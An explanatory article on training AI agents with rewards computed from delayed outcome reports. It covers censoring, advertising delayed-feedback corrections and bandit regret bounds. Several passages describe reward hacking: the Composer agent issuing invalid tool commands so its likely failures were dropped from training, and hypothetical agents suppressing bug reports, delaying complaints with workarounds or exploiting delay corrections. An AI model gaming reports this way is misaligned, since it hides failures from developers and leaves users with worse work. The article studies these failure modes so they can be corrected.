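# Rewarding AI agents when outcomes are reported rather than when they occur

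## What does it mean to reward an agent by report date?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to carry out a task, such as repairing software or answering customers. Developers often improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For real-world tasks, someone has to work out the reward from reports of the results, which arrive some time after the results occur. Rewarding by report date means computing the reward from the results reported by some cut-off, leaving out any that have occurred but not yet been reported and any that occur later.

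Some cut-off is unavoidable because nobody can wait forever to find out whether a repair holds. The cut-off causes two problems: late reports can distort training even when the agent does nothing improper, and an agent that can affect what people report, or when, can raise its reward without doing better work. No single field studies both. Relevant research is spread across learning theory, the statistics of incomplete data, work on advertising and pay, and AI safety, and much of it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

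### From action to reward

Suppose a coding agent repairs a fault in a billing program on day 0. On day 21 the program receives a kind of invoice that the agent overlooked, and the repair fails. The customer works around the problem at first, then files a bug report on day 32. Day 21 is the outcome time, when the result of the action occurs. Day 32 is the report time, when whoever assigns the reward learns of that result. The reporting lag is the difference, here eleven days. Many papers instead measure delay from the action, which would give 32 days. The distinction matters because the first 21 days depend on how long the fault lies dormant in the code, while the last eleven depend on what the customer does about it.

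The developer then records a label, which is the result used to train or score the agent, and a formula converts the label into a reward. Ideally the developer records the label after the report, but often it is recorded before.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents to forecast public events and runs through the whole sequence every day. At 20:00 the agent receives questions that should have answers by the next day, searches the web and commits to a probability for each. At 20:30 the following day the software looks up what happened, fills in the labels, computes the rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues note that events and public reporting are "not perfectly synchronized", so an event can be over before the website that should carry the result shows it. The system marks such a question unresolved and leaves it out of the scoring.

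A censored outcome is one that nobody has reported by the time the developer assigns the label. The developer can leave it out, wait for it, or fill in a default. Defaults are risky because they look just like reported outcomes. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) analyses a model in which a learner who sees a zero cannot tell whether the reward is truly zero or has yet to arrive.

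### One repair under three scoring rules

Suppose the developer of the billing agent treats the absence of a report as success. Whether the day 0 repair counts as a success then depends on the scoring rule and, under some rules, on the day the developer checks.

| Scoring rule | Label on day 14 | Label on day 30 | Label on day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received so far | success | success | failure |
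| Reports within 30 days of the action | none yet | success | success |
| Final outcome | none yet | none yet | failure |

Scoring each repair by the reports received so far gives it a label immediately. It also favours recent repairs, because people have had less time to complain about them.

A fixed evaluation window removes that unfairness by judging every action at the same age. Only reports that arrive within a set period after an action count towards its label. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used a 30-day window to study code changes that AI agents had written and popular open-source projects had accepted. It excluded changes that had been in place for less than 30 days, which left 4,505. The study could verify that 4.5% of these needed a fix within the window. About half of the fixes came in the first week, but the study cannot show how many more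 came after 30 days.

Older research on software defects suggests that a 30-day window may be too short. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues that defects took from one day to over eleven years to be found, with typical medians close to or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues considered a 90-day wait a good compromise. If a project's median is near 90 days, a 30-day window misses at least half of the defects that eventually appear.

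Researchers who build defect predictors call this wait verification latency, and some let labels change. *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that labels a code change defective as soon as someone traces a defect to it, and clean if a waiting time passes without one. A defect that surfaces later can still change the clean label to defective, but correcting the label does not reverse a training step that has already used the old one.

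Scoring by final outcome avoids the error but requires waiting. An evaluator should record a final success or failure only when no later event can change it, a condition Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) call outcome finality in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* Until then, it should report the case as unresolved. They replayed identical agent actions in which a requested change to stored data took effect either immediately or up to a quarter of a second later. An evaluator that scored the moment the agent stopped recorded failure in all 150 delayed trials, although every change later went through. In the 50 trials with no delay, the early and final labels agreed. Because Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays in, the results show how the error can arise but not how common it is. They also show that early scoring can make an agent look worse than it is. The direction of the error depends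 on the default label, which was failure for unfinished work here but is success for the billing repair when nothing is reported.

The outcome of a good repair may never be strictly final, because a fault could always turn up next year. The billing label also might be called disclosure-dependent, meaning that it changes only if someone chooses, or happens, to report. If the customer had put up with the fault, the file would have stayed wrong however long anyone waited.

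Even a report that arrives promptly may not establish who was at fault. Attribution is the rule for assigning credit or blame for an outcome, and the choice of rule can change the results considerably. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted any later fix that touched one of the same files, 22.9% of the agents' changes appeared to need one. The figure fell to 4.5% when they required evidence that the fix corrected that particular change.

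### What determines the delay

Theorists mostly study late feedback using the bandit, a learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it picked. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by not always picking the best arm. If the best arm pays μ* on average and the arm chosen in round t pays μₜ, the regret after T rounds is the expected sum of the differences μ* − μₜ. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, add a delay, so that the agent sees the reward for each pick only d rounds after making it. How much harm the delay does depends on how d is related to the reward.

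The delay in reporting an outcome may be unrelated to what the outcome is. If a bug tracker sends its test results once a week, passes and failures alike, the results received at any moment are incomplete but still a fair sample. The delay slows learning but does not bias it, provided that the developer leaves out missing results instead of filling them in with a default.

A delay is outcome-dependent when its length is statistically related to whether the result is good or bad. Lancewicki and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to surface. In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients receive treatment A and 100 receive treatment B. Treatment A harms 18 patients, all within a month. Treatment B harms 30, but only ten of them within a month. At the one-month mark, A seems to have gone well for 82 patients and B for 90, so a learner that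 relies on those counts will choose B, the worse treatment. The ranking is wrong because the delays differ between the treatments. If a third of the side effects had surfaced within the month for both, the counts would have been 94 for A and 90 for B, which are too high but in the right order.

When work is judged by complaints, the delay in learning the outcome depends on the outcome. A failure is known as soon as someone complains, while a success can be inferred only when the waiting period ends without a complaint. Online advertising has the same asymmetry, since a click registers at once but the lack of one is clear only after a while.

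In the remaining situation, unlike the earlier ones, the agent's behaviour affects when a result is reported, or whether it is reported at all. A repair agent might close a ticket before the customer has tried the new version, or silence the warning that would have exposed a fault. Until recently, little reinforcement learning research addressed this situation. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that surveys the field, Liotet (2023) reported knowing of no work on delays that the agent's own actions can alter.

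Only this last situation is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what its designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the term as a synonym of reward hacking. A related term is input tampering, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as manipulating the inputs of the reward function. Suppressing a bug report fits that description closely.

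*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to its edits, mostly within an hour. The training pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures then never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures. The case is relevant to report dates because a bad result that never enters the record is the extreme form of a delayed report.

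Gaming in this sense requires no intent. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points when they should have been working towards the end of the game. The agents did not know this was unwanted and were maximising the feedback they had. Gaming does require some behaviour that raises the score without improving the result. The learner choosing between treatments A and B is not gaming, because it cannot make a side effect appear later. Its labels are wrong because of how people measured the outcomes.

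Yet training on those labels can produce the same conduct. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns inside a model led to rewarded behaviour. The training uses what the model did and what reward followed, with no separate information about why the model did it. If repairs that fail slowly keep being labelled "success", the agent will make more of them, just as it would if it were choosing them because they fail slowly.

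The two problems are therefore hard to separate when an agent can choose among actions whose faults surface at different speeds. The agent cannot change how fast a given repair fails, but it can choose which repair to make. Its choices alone may not show whether it is following a habit left over from bad labels or responding to the timing of the score. A better test would be to change the evaluation window, tell the agent, and see what it does. An agent following a habit should carry on as before, while one responding to the timing should switch. The answer affects the remedy, because a statistician who knows how slowly B's side effects emerge can correct the comparison only for as long as that pattern holds, and an agent with influence over reporting can change it.

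### How this differs from ordinary delayed reward

Reinforcement learning has an older problem that sounds similar, called credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes, and trace it to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961. The standard example is chess, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) also uses. The reward comes only at the end of the game, but the last move does not deserve all of it. The problem has become harder with AI agents that work through long tasks. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that such a task can involve a hundred or more exchanges with tools and web pages, and that the simplest methods give the same penalty to one wrong step near the beginning and to dozens of correct steps after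 it.

The chess reward is still accurate when it arrives, since it matches whether the agent won. With the billing repair, there is only one action to credit, but the label was false on the day the developer recorded it. Even a perfect method of credit assignment would give the repair a false reward.

Liotet separates two easily confused meanings of "delayed reward." A designer may put the whole reward at the end of a task because scoring each step is too hard, as in chess. Or each step may have its own reward, which the agent collects only some steps later. Liotet observes that a collection delay usually slows learning without affecting the agent's final performance. But this holds only if the reward arrives and the learner is still waiting for it, and after a reporting cut-off the learner is no longer waiting.

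The two problems can also occur together. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that receives late rewards only as a lump sum, without being told which choice earned which part. A developer who sees a weekly total of complaints about an agent's work has much the same problem. Pike-Burke and colleagues proved that when the learner knows the average delay, the extra regret can be only slightly worse than if each reward had arrived labelled with its source.

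## How do late reports mislead a learner, and when can statistics correct them?

Much of the statistical work on late labels comes from online advertising. Advertisers often prefer to pay only when someone who clicks an ad later buys something, which the industry calls a conversion. The company that places the ads must predict how likely each click is to end in a sale, because it uses that prediction to decide how much to bid for ad space. Some sales follow within minutes and others take weeks. Researchers measure the delay from the click, which is the action, and treat a sale as reported the moment it happens.

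Many of their experiments use the same public records of about 16 million clicks from the advertising company Criteo, with a 30-day evaluation window. Li, Pan and colleagues found in *Follow the Prophet* (2021) that 60% of the eventual sales in these records came within a day of the click, 80% within a week and 90% within two weeks.

A company could wait the full 30 days before labelling anything, but its model would then always be learning about last month's campaigns and products. Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that delaying model updates by even five minutes could badly hurt performance at Twitter. Companies therefore label early, and the simplest way is to record a click with no sale so far as a failure. If the sale arrives later, that label was a false negative. False negatives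 make every ad look worse than it is, and they can reverse a ranking, as in the clinical trial with two treatments, because slow sales are more likely to be mislabelled than fast ones.

### Two ads compared after one day

Suppose 10% of clicks on ad A lead to a sale, after an average of three days, and 5% of clicks on ad B lead to a sale, after an average of half a day. Suppose also that both delays are exponentially distributed, so a pending sale is equally likely to arrive in the next hour however long it has been pending. If the mean delay is m days, the share of eventual sales that have arrived after t days is 1 − exp(−t/m).

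After one day, 28% of ad A's sales and 86% of ad B's have arrived. A learner that labels clicks at that point estimates a conversion rate of 2.8% for ad A and 4.3% for ad B, so it ranks ad B higher, though ad B is half as good. Even a million clicks on each ad, labeled after one day, would give the same two figures with greater apparent certainty. Waiting longer corrects the ranking. The two estimates become equal shortly after the second day, at about 4.9%, and ad A's reaches 9.0% after a week.

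### Chapelle's model of delay

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed treating a recent click without a sale as too early to judge. The model jointly estimates the probability p that a click ever leads to a sale and the rate λ at which pending sales arrive (one divided by the mean delay). Both can vary with features of the click, such as the campaign.

At any moment the record of a click takes one of two forms. If a sale has arrived after a delay d, the click must have been one that converts, which has probability p, and the delay must have been d, which has probability density λ exp(−λd). The likelihood of the record is the product:

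p λ exp(−λd)

If no sale has arrived after an elapsed time e, there are two possible explanations. Either the click will never convert, with probability 1 − p, or it will convert but the delay is longer than e, with probability p exp(−λe). The likelihood of silence is the sum:

1 − p + p exp(−λe)

Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the whole record most probable. When a click is new, e is near zero and the likelihood of seeing no sale yet is close to 1 for any p, so the click has almost no effect on the estimate. As the click ages without a sale, this likelihood falls towards 1 − p, the value for an ordinary failure. The model therefore gradually comes to count the click as a failure, and does so faster for ads whose sales usually come quickly.

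For ad A, the probability that no sale has been reported one day after a click is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.717, or 0.972. Sales still to come account for 0.072 of this, so a click on ad A with no reported sale after one day has a 7.4% chance of converting later. For ad B, the chance is only 0.7%. The table shows the expected numbers for 1,000 clicks on each ad.

| After one day | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
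| Sales reported | 28 | 43 |
| Clicks with no sale yet | 972 | 957 |
| Of these, clicks that will still convert | 72 | 7 |
| Eventual sales | 100 | 50 |

The calculation is easy when λ is known, but in practice the model has to infer it from the delays of the sales that have arrived, which can be hard. If every click is exactly a day old, the sales reported so far took 11.3 hours on average for ad A and 8.2 hours for ad B, so the model must infer a sixfold difference in mean delay from a gap of about three hours. With only 28 sales, ad A's average could easily be 12 hours or more by chance, and the data would then put no upper limit on its mean delay. The estimate becomes reliable only when the data include clicks of many ages, some old enough for the slow sales to have arrived.

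The model also assumes that the conversion probability stays fixed over time, that a sale is never undone, and that hardly any sales come after the evaluation window closes (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017, *Display advertising*). It further assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, which real delays often don't. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time.

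### Reweighting the early labels

Later researchers mostly kept the early labels and changed how much each one counts. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, note that the training labels and the true outcomes for the same clicks follow different distributions, which they call a feedback shift. A standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's contribution to training by the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the training data.

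For a reported sale, that ratio is one divided by the probability that a sale of this kind would have been reported by now. In the two-ad example, a first-day sale counts 3.5 times for ad A and 1.16 times for ad B. A click with no reported sale is weighted by the probability that it is a true failure, which is 0.93 for ad A and 0.99 for ad B. These weights recover the true totals of 100 sales and 900 failures for ad A, and 50 sales and 950 failures for ad B.

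The weights depend on how quickly sales arrive. To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend that data collection stopped seven days earlier, check which recorded sales would have been missing then, and train a separate model to predict this from a click's features and age. They don't need to assume that the delays follow a particular distribution.

On the Criteo data, Yasui and colleagues' method reduced the log loss, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, to 0.393, compared with 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.408 for a model that ignored delay. Training took about two hours, against 140 for Chapelle's model. In a two-week live test on one campaign, the weighted model brought in 31% more sales than an unweighted one, with 28% more spending. The unweighted model had undervalued clicks and therefore bid too little, so the correction mainly let the company buy more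 ads at about the same cost per sale. Yasui and colleagues chose this campaign because, of the three they had tested on past data, it was the only one with a statistically significant gain. It also had the longest evaluation window, at seven days, against one and three for the others.

Companies that update their models continuously needed a different method, because they don't keep examples after training on them. To predict clicks on video ads at Twitter, Ktena and colleagues immediately fed every ad view into training as a failure. If the user later clicked, they fed the same view in again as a success. Each view that leads to a click is therefore counted as both a failure and a success, so the model learns too low a click rate. If the true rate is p, the share of successes in the training stream is p/(1 + p). With a true rate of 10%, 1,000 views produce 1,000 failures and 100 successes,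 and the model learns a rate of 9.1%.

The size of this error is known, so the developer can reverse it by dividing the learned rate by one minus itself, which gives back 10%. The developer can instead correct the examples during training with importance weights. In Twitter's live tests, revenue per thousand ad requests was 55% higher than with the uncorrected method. However, the formula is exact only when late successes enter the stream in their proper proportion. A new ad adds many failures to the stream before its first slow successes arrive, so the model still underestimates the ad's success rate.

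Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, noticed that replaying only the successes makes the kinds of users and products that convert appear too often in the training data. Their method, DEFER, also replays the clicks that end in failure, so every click appears twice. In a live test at the Chinese company Alibaba, DEFER raised the conversion rate by 8.5%, but the model it was compared with had not been updated on recent data.

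Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, found a flaw that these streaming methods share. Reducing the weight of a false negative does not change its label, so the example still pushes the prediction in the wrong direction, but less strongly. Their method, DEFUSE, first estimates the probability that each apparent failure is a sale still to come. It then trains on the example partly as a success and partly as a failure. A day-old click on ad A with no reported sale would count as 7.4% success and 92.6% failure, before any further weighting.

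Researchers usually score such methods by how much they close the gap between a basic model and one trained on the final labels, which no company could have had at the time. They measure the gap in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a click that converts above one that does not. On the Criteo data, DEFUSE closed 52% of the gap, and the best earlier method closed 46%. On data from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, an extended version closed 66%, against 52%. The conversion rate rose 2.3% in a live test of the extended version.

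These percentages mean little outside the paper that reports them. Gu and colleagues report that DEFER closes 90% of the gap on Criteo, while Chen and colleagues report 39% for the same method on the same records. The underlying AUC scores are nearly identical, at 0.839 and 0.838. The percentages differ mostly because Chen and colleagues started with a better basic model.

A simple alternative, which most papers before 2021 barely discussed, is to wait a fixed time before labelling. Li, Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets, choosing the waiting time carefully for each. None of the earlier corrections they tested, including those of Yasui and Ktena, did better than using the best waiting time. Their own method, which blends predictions made for several waiting times, was the only one that did.

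### The methods of 2026

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, has the strongest recent results. It treats the conversion rate seen after a short wait as the final conversion rate multiplied by the share of sales that arrive within that wait. Early labels give only the product, so Ad A's 2.8% after one day could come from a final rate of 10% with 28% of sales in, or from a final rate of 3% with 94% in. To separate the two factors, a learner needs timing information from sales that arrive later.

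TWICE therefore trains two models on two data streams. Each click enters the first stream once, after an hour, and trains the model of final conversion. Each sale enters the second stream whenever it arrives and trains only the model of delay.

The second stream also needs a correction, because the sales that arrive on a given day come from clicks on many different dates. Suppose half of an ad's buyers purchase on the day of the click and half a week later. If the ad had 2,000 clicks a day last week and has 1,000 today, two thirds of today's sales will come from week-old clicks, and buyers will seem slower than they are. TWICE allows for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of sales it predicts from the clicks made that long ago.

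Li, Sha and colleagues reran the older methods under the same conditions. One of them, MISS, a 2024 method that combines predictions from several waiting periods, came second overall. The table shows the share of the AUC gap each method closed.

| Method | Criteo data | Kuaishou's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model (2014) | 18% | 9% |
| Importance weighting (2020) | 34% | 25% |
| DEFUSE (2022) | 48% | 19% |
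| MISS (2024) | 57% | 56% |
| TWICE (2026) | 82% | 73% |

In an eight-day live test, TWICE brought in 2.1% more sales than Kuaishou's existing model, which used a form of importance weighting. The old model predicted 96% as many sales as occurred, and TWICE predicted 99%. Kuaishou then adopted TWICE for all its traffic. The gain is much smaller than Yasui and colleagues' 31%, presumably because Kuaishou's existing model already corrected for delay.

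A simpler approach is to use only labels that can no longer change. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) divides the evaluation window into periods and predicts, for each one, the chance of a sale given that none has come earlier. It trains each prediction only on clicks whose outcome for that period is settled. With periods ending after one day, one week and 30 days, the chances for ad A would be 2.8%, 6.4% and 1.1%, which combine to 10%. The first is estimated from yesterday's clicks and the last from clicks a month old. This keeps false negatives out of the training data, but the forecast of slow sales relies on buyers still behaving as they did a month ago. The method matched Yasui and colleagues' importance weighting but did not clearly beat it.

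The remaining recent work, *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption that a sale is never undone. It studies purchases on Taobao that the buyer may later return for a refund. Sales that haven't been reported yet make an ad look too bad, while missing refunds make it look too good. Late refunds are the closest thing measured in advertising to the billing repair that seems to work until someone complains. The paper's method handles the two delays separately, with importance weights for each, and closed 12 percentage points more of the gap than the best earlier method.

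They also found that delay and outcome are correlated. Users who buy often tend to buy sooner after a click, and users who return a lot of goods tend to ask for refunds sooner. A correction that used the same delay for everyone would therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

### The assumption that the corrections share

Yasui and colleagues' weight for a reported sale is an instance of a general tool, the inverse-probability-of-censoring weight. A statistician takes every case whose result is known and divides it by the probability that a case like it would have a known result by now. Write r = 1 if the result is in and r = 0 if it is not, y for the result, and G(x) for the probability that the result is in for cases with recorded features x. The corrected average over n cases is:

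(1/n) Σ r y / G(x)

This works because r averages G(x) among cases with features x, so r/G(x) averages one and the cases that are present make up for similar ones that are missing. The step is valid only if r is unrelated to y among cases with the same recorded features, meaning that the delay carries no information about the result beyond what those features give. Statisticians call this non-informative censoring.

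Suppose an agent makes 200 repairs, and a reviewer eventually passes or fails each one. Of 100 easy repairs, 90 will pass, and all the verdicts arrive within a week. Of 100 hard repairs, 50 will pass, but only 50 of the 100 verdicts arrive within a week. The true pass rate is 70%. If the 50 early verdicts on hard repairs are a fair sample, 25 of them are passes, and the raw pass rate after a week is 115 out of 150, or 77%. Counting each early hard verdict twice, to make up for the half that are missing, gives 140 out of 200, or the true rate of 70%.

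Now suppose reviewers approve good work quickly but argue longer over bad work, so that all 50 early verdicts on hard repairs are passes. The raw pass rate is 93% and the weighted rate is 95%, so weighting makes the estimate slightly worse. The weights correct for the imbalance between easy and hard repairs, which was recorded, but not for the fact that early verdicts are more often passes than late ones on equally hard repairs.

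The ad models need a version of the same assumption. They count the absence of a reported sale as evidence against one, but only as much as past delays justify. This requires that, among clicks with the same recorded features, pending sales arrive on the same schedule as earlier ones. Li, Sha and colleagues acknowledge that TWICE is exact only if buyers within each group share a stable pattern of delay, and that live traffic only approximates this.

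### Why the data cannot confirm it

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that the assumption of independence cannot be tested from the data when one event hides another. Suppose animals are exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has an age at which it would die of each cause if that were the only one, but the experimenter sees only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Tsiatis showed that, however these ages are related, there is another set of ages, independent of each other, that would produce exactly the same records, so no amount of data can tell the two apart. A good fit is not evidence of independence either, since a model that assumes independence can always be made to fit perfectly.

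The error can be large. Tsiatis's example has two related causes of death. For one choice of parameter values, 37% of animals would survive to age ten if only the first cause existed, but a calculation whose only mistake is to assume the causes are independent gives 14%.

For late reports, the competing events are a failure report and anything that ends the chance of one. Suppose an agent repairs software for 100 customers. Thirty cancel their contracts the next day without comment, and 20 of the other 70 report a fault within a month. These records are consistent with different failure rates for the 100 repairs. The rate is about 29% if the cancellations had nothing to do with the repairs, 50% if all 30 customers left because the repair had failed, and 20% if all 30 of those repairs were sound.

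Extra information can narrow the range. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, showed that recorded features of each case can make the hidden distribution recoverable, but only if those features affect timing in certain specified ways. An analyst who relies on this result is replacing one assumption with another. Advertisers are better placed, because nearly every sale shows up within 30 days and they can check last month's predictions against what happened. By contrast, a developer who relies on complaints may never find out what happened with the customers who didn't complain.

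### When the agent changes the delay

Checking against last month is useful only if delays have not changed. Shoppers have no reason to time their purchases to suit a model's training, but advertising partners who are paid by the sale sometimes have an incentive to influence the timing of sales. An agent whose reward depends on early reports has a similar incentive, and the corrections can then mislead the developer.

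Suppose an AI agent writes ads, and the developer scores each one after a day. Past sales took three days on average, so the developer corrects for late sales by counting each first-day sale as 3.5 sales. The agent then produces an ad with a countdown clock. Only 5% of clicks on it lead to a sale, but buyers hurry, so the mean delay falls to half a day. After one day the ad has 43 sales per 1,000 clicks, which the correction raises to an estimated conversion rate of 15%. An ordinary ad with a true rate of 10% and the usual delay is estimated at 10%, so the worse ad scores higher. It would also have scored higher without the correction, but its estimate would have been 4.3%, close to its true rate of 5%.

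Delaying bad news also raises the agent's reward, because it makes the corrected failure count too low. Suppose 10% of an agent's repairs fail and complaints have taken half a day to arrive on average, so the developer adds 16% to the first-day count to account for later ones. If the agent starts supplying a temporary workaround with each repair, and the mean delay rises to three days, the corrected failure rate after a day is 3.3% instead of 10%.

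In both cases the developer used the agent's earlier behaviour to estimate how quickly reports arrive, then used that estimate to judge behaviour that changed the speed. A correction fitted to slow sales gives high scores to anything that speeds sales up, whether or not the agent understands the correction.

The developer can refit the delay model but must wait for the slow reports, and the agent may have changed its behaviour again by the time they arrive. Frequent updating, as in TWICE, shortens this lag but does not remove it. If the agent can stop some reports from ever being made, refitting does not help, because an agent whose repairs rarely fail can leave the same records as one whose customers have no way to complain.

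## What can a learner guarantee when the delay depends on the outcome?

The advertising corrections estimate how slowly results arrive, and they fail when that estimate is wrong. Bandit theorists mostly assume as little as possible about the delays and work out how much reward a learner can lose in the worst case. Late reports do little harm beyond the wait itself if good and bad results arrive at the same speed. When the speeds differ, a learner can still find the best option as long as few enough results stay hidden, but once too many are hidden, no method works.

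### The cost of waiting

In the delayed bandit that Lancewicki and colleagues study, the learner picks one of K arms in each of T rounds. Each pick draws a reward between 0 and 1, together with the delay from the pick to the report, from a fixed distribution for that arm. The learner earns the reward even if the report never arrives. A report gives the arm and the reward but not the round of the pick, so the learner can't tell how long the report took.

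Without delay, a good learner's regret is of the order of

Σ log T / Δᵢ

where Δᵢ, the gap, is how far arm i's average reward falls short of the best arm's. Telling an arm with gap Δ from the best arm takes roughly log T / Δ² picks, and each pick loses Δ.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that a learner can keep an ordinary bandit algorithm if the delay is unrelated to the reward. The learner stores reports in a separate queue for each arm. When the algorithm selects an arm, the learner gives it the next report from that arm's queue, or keeps picking that arm until a report arrives if the queue is empty. The algorithm then runs exactly as it would without delay, and the only extra loss comes from picks made while waiting. For each arm, this loss is at most the gap between its average reward and the best arm's, times the largest number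 of reports outstanding at once.

When the learner makes one pick per round, the average number of unreported outcomes is at most the mean delay. In one example, two arms succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and the learner picks for 60,000 rounds with a mean delay of 100 rounds. For one standard algorithm, the bound in Joulani and colleagues gives a regret of at most 441 successes without delay, and the delay adds at most 38 to that limit.

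Delay increases regret more when an adversary sets the rewards. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, and each copy waits for the report on its last choice before choosing again. A constant delay of 99 rounds requires 100 copies, each learning from a hundredth of the data. A regret bound that grows as √T then becomes ten times as large.

The mean delay is a poor measure when some reports never arrive, because it is then infinite. Lancewicki and colleagues replaced it with a quantile, d(q), the number of rounds within which a share q of the reports arrive. The regret is then of the order of

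(1/q) Σ log T / Δᵢ + d(q)

for whichever q makes the total smallest. If 10% of reports go missing at random and the rest are immediate, setting q to 0.9 raises the ordinary cost by 11% and adds no waiting time.

The method is a form of successive elimination. It picks the remaining arms in turn, and drops an arm once the highest plausible value of its average reward is below the lowest plausible value for some other arm. Taking turns matters when reports are late. UCB, a more familiar method, always picks the arm with the highest plausible value. With K arms and a fixed delay of d rounds, UCB can pick one arm for about d rounds before any report changes that value, then do the same with the next, so its extra regret can grow as K × d. The extra regret of successive elimination is of order d. In a simulation with 20 arms, successive elimination began to outperform UCB once the delay reached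 about 200 rounds.

### Why averages of returned results fail

Both guarantees require the reports received from an arm to be a fair sample of its results. Joulani and colleagues' proof treats delay as a reshuffling of the results. This keeps the sample fair if the reshuffling is unrelated to the results, but not if it moves failures to the front. *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (Van den Akker, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the travel company Booking.com, where a less appealing recommendation may make a user hesitate longer.

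A simplified version of an experiment by Lancewicki and colleagues shows how badly a learner can do when the delay depends on the outcome. A developer sends each of 60,000 jobs, one per round, to one of two repair methods. The thorough method succeeds 60% of the time and the quick method 40%. The thorough method's failures are obvious at once, but its successes take 5,000 rounds to confirm. With the quick method, successes are obvious at once and failures take 5,000 rounds to surface.

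For the first 5,000 rounds, the reported success rate is 0% for the thorough method and 100% for the quick method. Ordinary elimination therefore drops the thorough method after about 440 jobs and never tries it again. Over the whole run, this loses about 12,000 successes, nearly as many as using the quick method from the start.

In the original experiment, which had three arms and the same pattern of delays, ordinary elimination also dropped the best arm. UCB, which never drops an arm permanently, chose the worse arms more often early and never made up the loss.

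### Filling in the missing results both ways

Lancewicki and colleagues' solution is optimistic-pessimistic successive elimination. Suppose the learner has picked an arm m times and received n reports, with rewards adding up to S. The method repeats these steps:

1. Pick each remaining arm once and collect any reports that have arrived.
2. Work out a pessimistic average for each arm, S/m, which counts every missing reward as 0.
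3. Work out an optimistic average, (S + m − n)/m, which counts every missing reward as 1.
4. Lower the pessimistic average and raise the optimistic one by √(2 log T / m), to allow for chance.
5. Drop any arm whose upper bound is now below another arm's lower bound.

The average of all m rewards must lie between the pessimistic and optimistic averages, whatever the missing rewards turn out to be. This range holds regardless of why some reports are missing. The table shows the expected range for each repair method, before allowing for chance.

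| Jobs given to each method | Thorough method | Quick method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% to 60% | 40% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 45% to 60% | 40% to 55% |
| 22,000 | 53% to 60% | 40% to 47% |

After 1,000 jobs each, the ranges overlap widely and the learner keeps both methods. The ranges narrow because only the last 5,000 rounds can have reports outstanding, and these become a smaller share of the total. After about 22,000 jobs each, the ranges no longer overlap, even with the allowance for chance, which is by then about three percentage points, so the learner drops the quick method.

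By then it has lost about 4,400 successes. With no delay, the same rule would have needed about 2,200 jobs each and lost 440. The extra loss of roughly 4,000 is similar in size to the delay of 5,000 rounds, and it would grow only slightly in a longer run.

The general guarantee has the same two parts. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most

Σ log T / Δᵢ + log K × [ maxᵢ dᵢ(1 − Δᵢ/4) + d\*(1 − Δₘᵢₙ/4) ]

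The sum is the usual regret from telling the arms apart. The brackets contain two waiting times. The first is the time the slowest of the worse arms takes to deliver all but a small share of its reports, where that share is a quarter of the arm's gap. The second, marked with a star, is the corresponding time for the best arm, using the smallest gap, Δₘᵢₙ. The factor log K arises because the arms take turns during the wait, so the loss on each depends on how many others remain. The constants in the proof are too large for the formula to be useful for a run of 60,000 rounds, but it shows what the regret depends on.

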